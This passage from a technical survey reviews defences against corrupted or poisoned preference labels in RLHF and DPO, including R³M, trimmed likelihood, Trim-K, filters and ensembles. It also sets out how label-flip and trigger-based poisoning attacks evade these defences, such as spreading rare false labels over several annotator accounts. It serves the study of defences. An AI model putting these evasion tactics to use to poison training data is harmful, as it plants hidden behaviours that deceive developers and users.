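Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do not assume a common error rate. They assume that most comparisons are honest and that a few may be biased by any amount. Their method, R³M, adds an offset $\delta_i$ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison and fits the offsets together with the rewards, with a penalty that keeps most offsets at zero:

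$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w^i) - r(y_l^i) + \delta_i\big) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big]$$

The best offset has a simple formula, so the extra computation is negligible. If λ = 0.5, R³M adds an offset whenever the reward model ranks a pair against its label, which caps the label's weight at 0.5. In the earlier example, where the model already scored the better answer two units higher, an honest label had a weight of 0.12 and a reversed one had 0.88. The offset cuts 0.88 to 0.5, which is still about four times the honest label's weight. R³M therefore reduces the effect of isolated errors, but many flips in the same direction can still mislead the model.

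Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most of order (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons and m is the number of rewards to learn. If s is no larger than m, the rewards are about as accurate as they would be with clean data. However, the theorem uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. Raising an offset then always increases the penalty by more than it improves the fit, so every offset stays at zero and the method reduces to ordinary fitting. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary fitting tolerates a few errors, but it doesn't show that offsets help. It also assumes that offsets are bounded, which excludes an attacker who reverses a label with certainty.

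The evidence for offsets is therefore experimental. In one test, Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on comparisons and flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. The table gives the return as a share of what the robot earns when it trains on the true reward:

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah: ordinary | HalfCheetah: R³M | Ant: ordinary | Ant: R³M | Hopper: ordinary | Hopper: R³M |
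|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R³M usually did better, but when a quarter of the labels were wrong, neither method produced a useful robot.

They also combined the offsets with DPO and trained Llama 2 7B on two public datasets without adding errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 800 prompts. R³M won 64.1% of dialogues and 62.1% of summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. Sampling error alone is about 1.7 points for each figure. Dropout, a general guard against overfitting, won 61.9% of dialogues but only 53.9% of summaries. R³M gave offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the rest.

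### An arbitrary share of the data

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the attacker inspects all the comparisons and can alter both the recorded behaviours and the labels in any share ε of them. The learner uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward function and the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that together give the highest likelihood, and ignores the rest. The search alternates between keeping the comparisons that are most likely under the current reward function and refitting the reward function to them.

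Suppose 80 of 100 honest annotators prefer A to B, which implies a reward difference of log(80/20) = 1.39. An attacker flips ten labels, leaving 70 against 30, and ordinary fitting gives 0.85. Trimming the ten least likely labels leaves 70 against 20, or 1.25, which is much closer to the true value. But without an attack, trimming would leave 80 against 10 and inflate the difference to 2.08. To exaggerate A's lead, an attacker can instead flip ten labels from B to A. Trimming then removes every remaining vote for B, and only the method's cap on the size of the rewards limits the difference.

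The learner then passes the estimated rewards to a corruption-robust offline algorithm, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. If the data cover every direction among the features, the policy's shortfall is proportional to $\epsilon^{1-o(1)}$. With 1% corruption and a 5% chance of failure, the $o(1)$ in the exponent multiplies the shortfall by about 14 compared with a rate of $\epsilon$. A further factor grows exponentially with the size of the trajectories' features and can reach about 560 for ten-step trajectories.

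When the data cover only the behaviours that matter, the learner considers every reward function that fits them nearly as well as the best one and guards against the worst of these. As the corruption ε falls, the learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to √ε under one assumption about coverage and $\epsilon^{1/4}$ under another. In the second case, cutting the corruption to a hundredth cuts the shortfall only to about a third. The researchers tested the methods only in preliminary simulations on a grid.

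*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends this to several agents, each with its own preferences over the same pairs of behaviours. The learner estimates one reward function per agent and looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. With n agents, the total they could still gain by deviating is at most proportional to $n\epsilon^{1-o(1)}$ under full coverage, and to $n\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the data cover only the equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it. The methods for both cases are computationally impractical, and the first has to evaluate every joint policy. The paper therefore gives a faster algorithm, also with an $n\sqrt{\epsilon}$ guarantee, for a weaker kind of equilibrium in which agents may coordinate their actions.

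### At most K flips chosen by an attacker

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can flip the labels of any K of the N pairs but can't change anything else. The policies are log-linear, so the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)^\top\theta}$, where ψ is a fixed feature vector of length at most 1 and θ holds the parameters to learn. Let $v_i$ be the winner's features minus the loser's in pair i. Flipping that pair's label shifts its DPO gradient by exactly $\beta v_i$, whatever the value of θ.

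The defender can therefore calculate, before training, how much damage flipping each label could do, using the impact score $s_i = \beta\|v_i\|_2$. Reversing a label changes only the sign of $v_i$, so the score is the same whether or not the attacker has flipped it. Trim-K ranks the pairs by score, discards the K highest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest, without trying to identify which labels are false.

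The resulting gradient differs from the one that DPO would have on the full, clean dataset for two reasons. Discarding pairs changes the average gradient even if every label is honest, and some flips may survive among the pairs that remain. With $s_{(j)}$ as the j-th highest score, Yang and colleagues bound the sum of the two errors by

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{trimming bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

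Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, with K = 100 and β = 1, and the 100 highest scores are 2 and the next is 1. The trimming bias is at most (100 + 200)/10,000 = 0.030, and the surviving attack adds at most 100/9,900, or about 0.010, for a total of about 0.040. Without any defence, the attacker does best by flipping the 100 pairs with a score of 2, which shifts the average gradient by at most 200/10,000 = 0.020. Trimming therefore halves the attacker's influence but doubles the guaranteed bound on the total error.

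Whatever the numbers, the closed-form bound can never be smaller than the undefended worst case, because it includes that worst case, $\sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}/N$. The theorem limits the error under every attack with up to K flips, even if the attacker knows the defence. It does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues say that it does not rank methods. The actual trimming bias can be far below its bound. If the honest gradients of the discarded pairs have the same average as the others, discarding them adds no bias, and the total error in the example is at most about 0.010.

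The gradient bound limits how much the attack can change the learned policy. Suppose training starts from the same parameters with and without the attack and stays within a limited distance of them. After any number of steps, the two sets of parameters differ by at most Δ/μ, where Δ is the gradient error and μ is the smallest curvature of the trimmed loss. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at most ½(Δ/μ)². This limit applies to each prompt separately, so it would also cover a prompt that contains a trigger, unlike a limit on average loss.

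However, μ can be very small. In the example, it is at most 1/(4d) with d features. With 10 features, the parameter bound is at least 1.6 and the KL bound at least 1.3. With 384 features, the number in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the bounds are at least 62 and 1,900, which is too large to be useful.

Two variants are meant to reduce these drawbacks. Soft-Trim-K keeps the K highest-scoring pairs but gives them smaller weights, the smallest going to the highest-scoring pair. The other penalizes moving away from the starting parameters, which increases the curvature but adds its own bias.

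### Tests of the trimming methods

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. They used a small frozen text encoder to turn each answer into 384 features, so they did not train a language model. In each attack, they flipped 30% of the labels, and they gave the defender the correct K. The random attack picks pairs at random, and the top-impact attack flips those with the highest scores. The targeted attack uses an algorithm from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, which picks flips whose shifts add up to the gradient that the attacker needs. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean labels, so lower is better:

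| Method | No attack | Random | Top-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO with less weight on high-loss pairs | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

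Trim-K works very well against the top-impact attack because it discards exactly the pairs the attacker flipped. Its remaining error of 0.018 is the trimming bias, and it has the same error on clean data if the defender wrongly assumes K = 48,000. Soft-Trim-K's error is only 0.007 in that case.

The targeted attack is harder to defend against because only 42% of its flips score high enough for Trim-K to remove. Trim-K discards about 20,000 false labels along with 28,000 correct ones, and using it alone is worse than having no defence. The penalty alone cuts the error from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowers it only slightly further, to 0.118. Robust DPO is the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, as one would expect from its constant push towards the recorded labels.

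The benefit of the penalised methods also depends on the size of the attack. In smaller tests on three datasets, they were clearly closer to the clean policy than plain DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, but further from it at 5%. On the Reddit data, for example, the penalty raised the distance at 5% from 0.015 to 0.030. Most of the successful attacks on language models described earlier used 5% or less, although they aimed at a single behaviour or trigger, which an average distance from the clean policy can easily miss.

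The defender must also choose K. Yang and colleagues fixed the attack at 20% of the labels and varied the assumed share from 0 to 32%. With the penalty, every choice beat plain DPO, including K = 0, which uses only the penalty. For trimming without the penalty, the best K on held-out data was nearly always zero. They chose K by comparing each policy with the clean policy, which a real defender doesn't have.

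### Filters, annotators and ensembles

Unlike Trim-K, filters try to find the false labels, and different filters use different criteria. Trimmed likelihood discards the comparisons that the model fits worst, but Pathmanathan and colleagues caught most of their selected poison by removing the pairs that the model fitted best. Both criteria can make sense. A random error contradicts the honest comparisons around it, so the model fits it badly. A trigger appears only in the poisoned pairs, so nothing contradicts it and the model can learn it easily.

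A filter that relies on a model trained on the poisoned data can also reinforce the attack. The method in the last row of the table is a mild version of such a filter, and it did worse than plain DPO against all three attacks. Yang and colleagues explain that as the model starts to fit the false labels, the honest comparisons that contradict them get a high loss and therefore less weight.

Bukharin and colleagues tried discarding pairs outright. They trained a DPO model on all the data, removed the pairs whose two responses it gave similar rewards, and trained a second model on the rest. On the original datasets, the second model had a win rate of 62.6% on summarization, slightly higher than R³M's, but only 55.1% on dialogue, lower than plain DPO's. The method also doubled the amount of training.

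Checking annotators instead of labels works when someone lies consistently, as in the trust-weighting experiments described earlier. An attacker who lies rarely is much harder to catch. Suppose honest annotators agree with the consensus 75% of the time, and an attacker reverses 20 of its 400 otherwise honest labels. Its expected agreement falls to 72.5%, but an honest annotator's figure varies by about 2.2 points by chance, so the attacker wouldn't stand out. Eleven such accounts could supply the 212 poisoned pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model.

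Another idea is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Developers use such ensembles against overoptimisation, where a policy finds answers that one reward model overrates. Ensembles can fail against poisoning because models trained on the same false comparisons can all learn the same false preference, and so agree. Giving each model its own part of the data, as COPA does for policies, helps only if the poison reaches fewer than half of the parts. If 212 poisoned pairs were spread at random over 50 parts, nearly every part would contain some.

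### The policy that clean data would have produced

All these guarantees are relative to honest preferences and hold only in simplified settings. Trim-K's bounds limit how far the learned policy can be from the one DPO would have learned from the clean labels, and they apply to log-linear policies with fixed features. The guarantees for R³M and trimmed likelihood are relative to the rewards behind the honest answers, and they apply when those rewards form a finite table or are linear in known features.

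A language model learns its own features, so the effect of a flip changes during training and scores calculated beforehand go out of date. Yang and colleagues tested a small neural network with eight hidden units on top of the frozen encoder. Under a 30% targeted attack, trimming alone was again worse than no defence (0.297 against 0.213). Trimming with the penalty reached 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the figure for trimming with the penalty to 0.106. They have no proof for this case. Recalculating the scores for a large language model would take a lot of computation, because it requires a gradient for every pair.

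The clean policy may itself be flawed. Yang and colleagues note that distance from it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. If honest annotators reward a confident tone over accuracy, a perfect defence would reproduce that bias. The 10.8% of summary comparisons that R³M discounted were in the original dataset, so a policy at zero distance from clean DPO would have learned from any errors in them.
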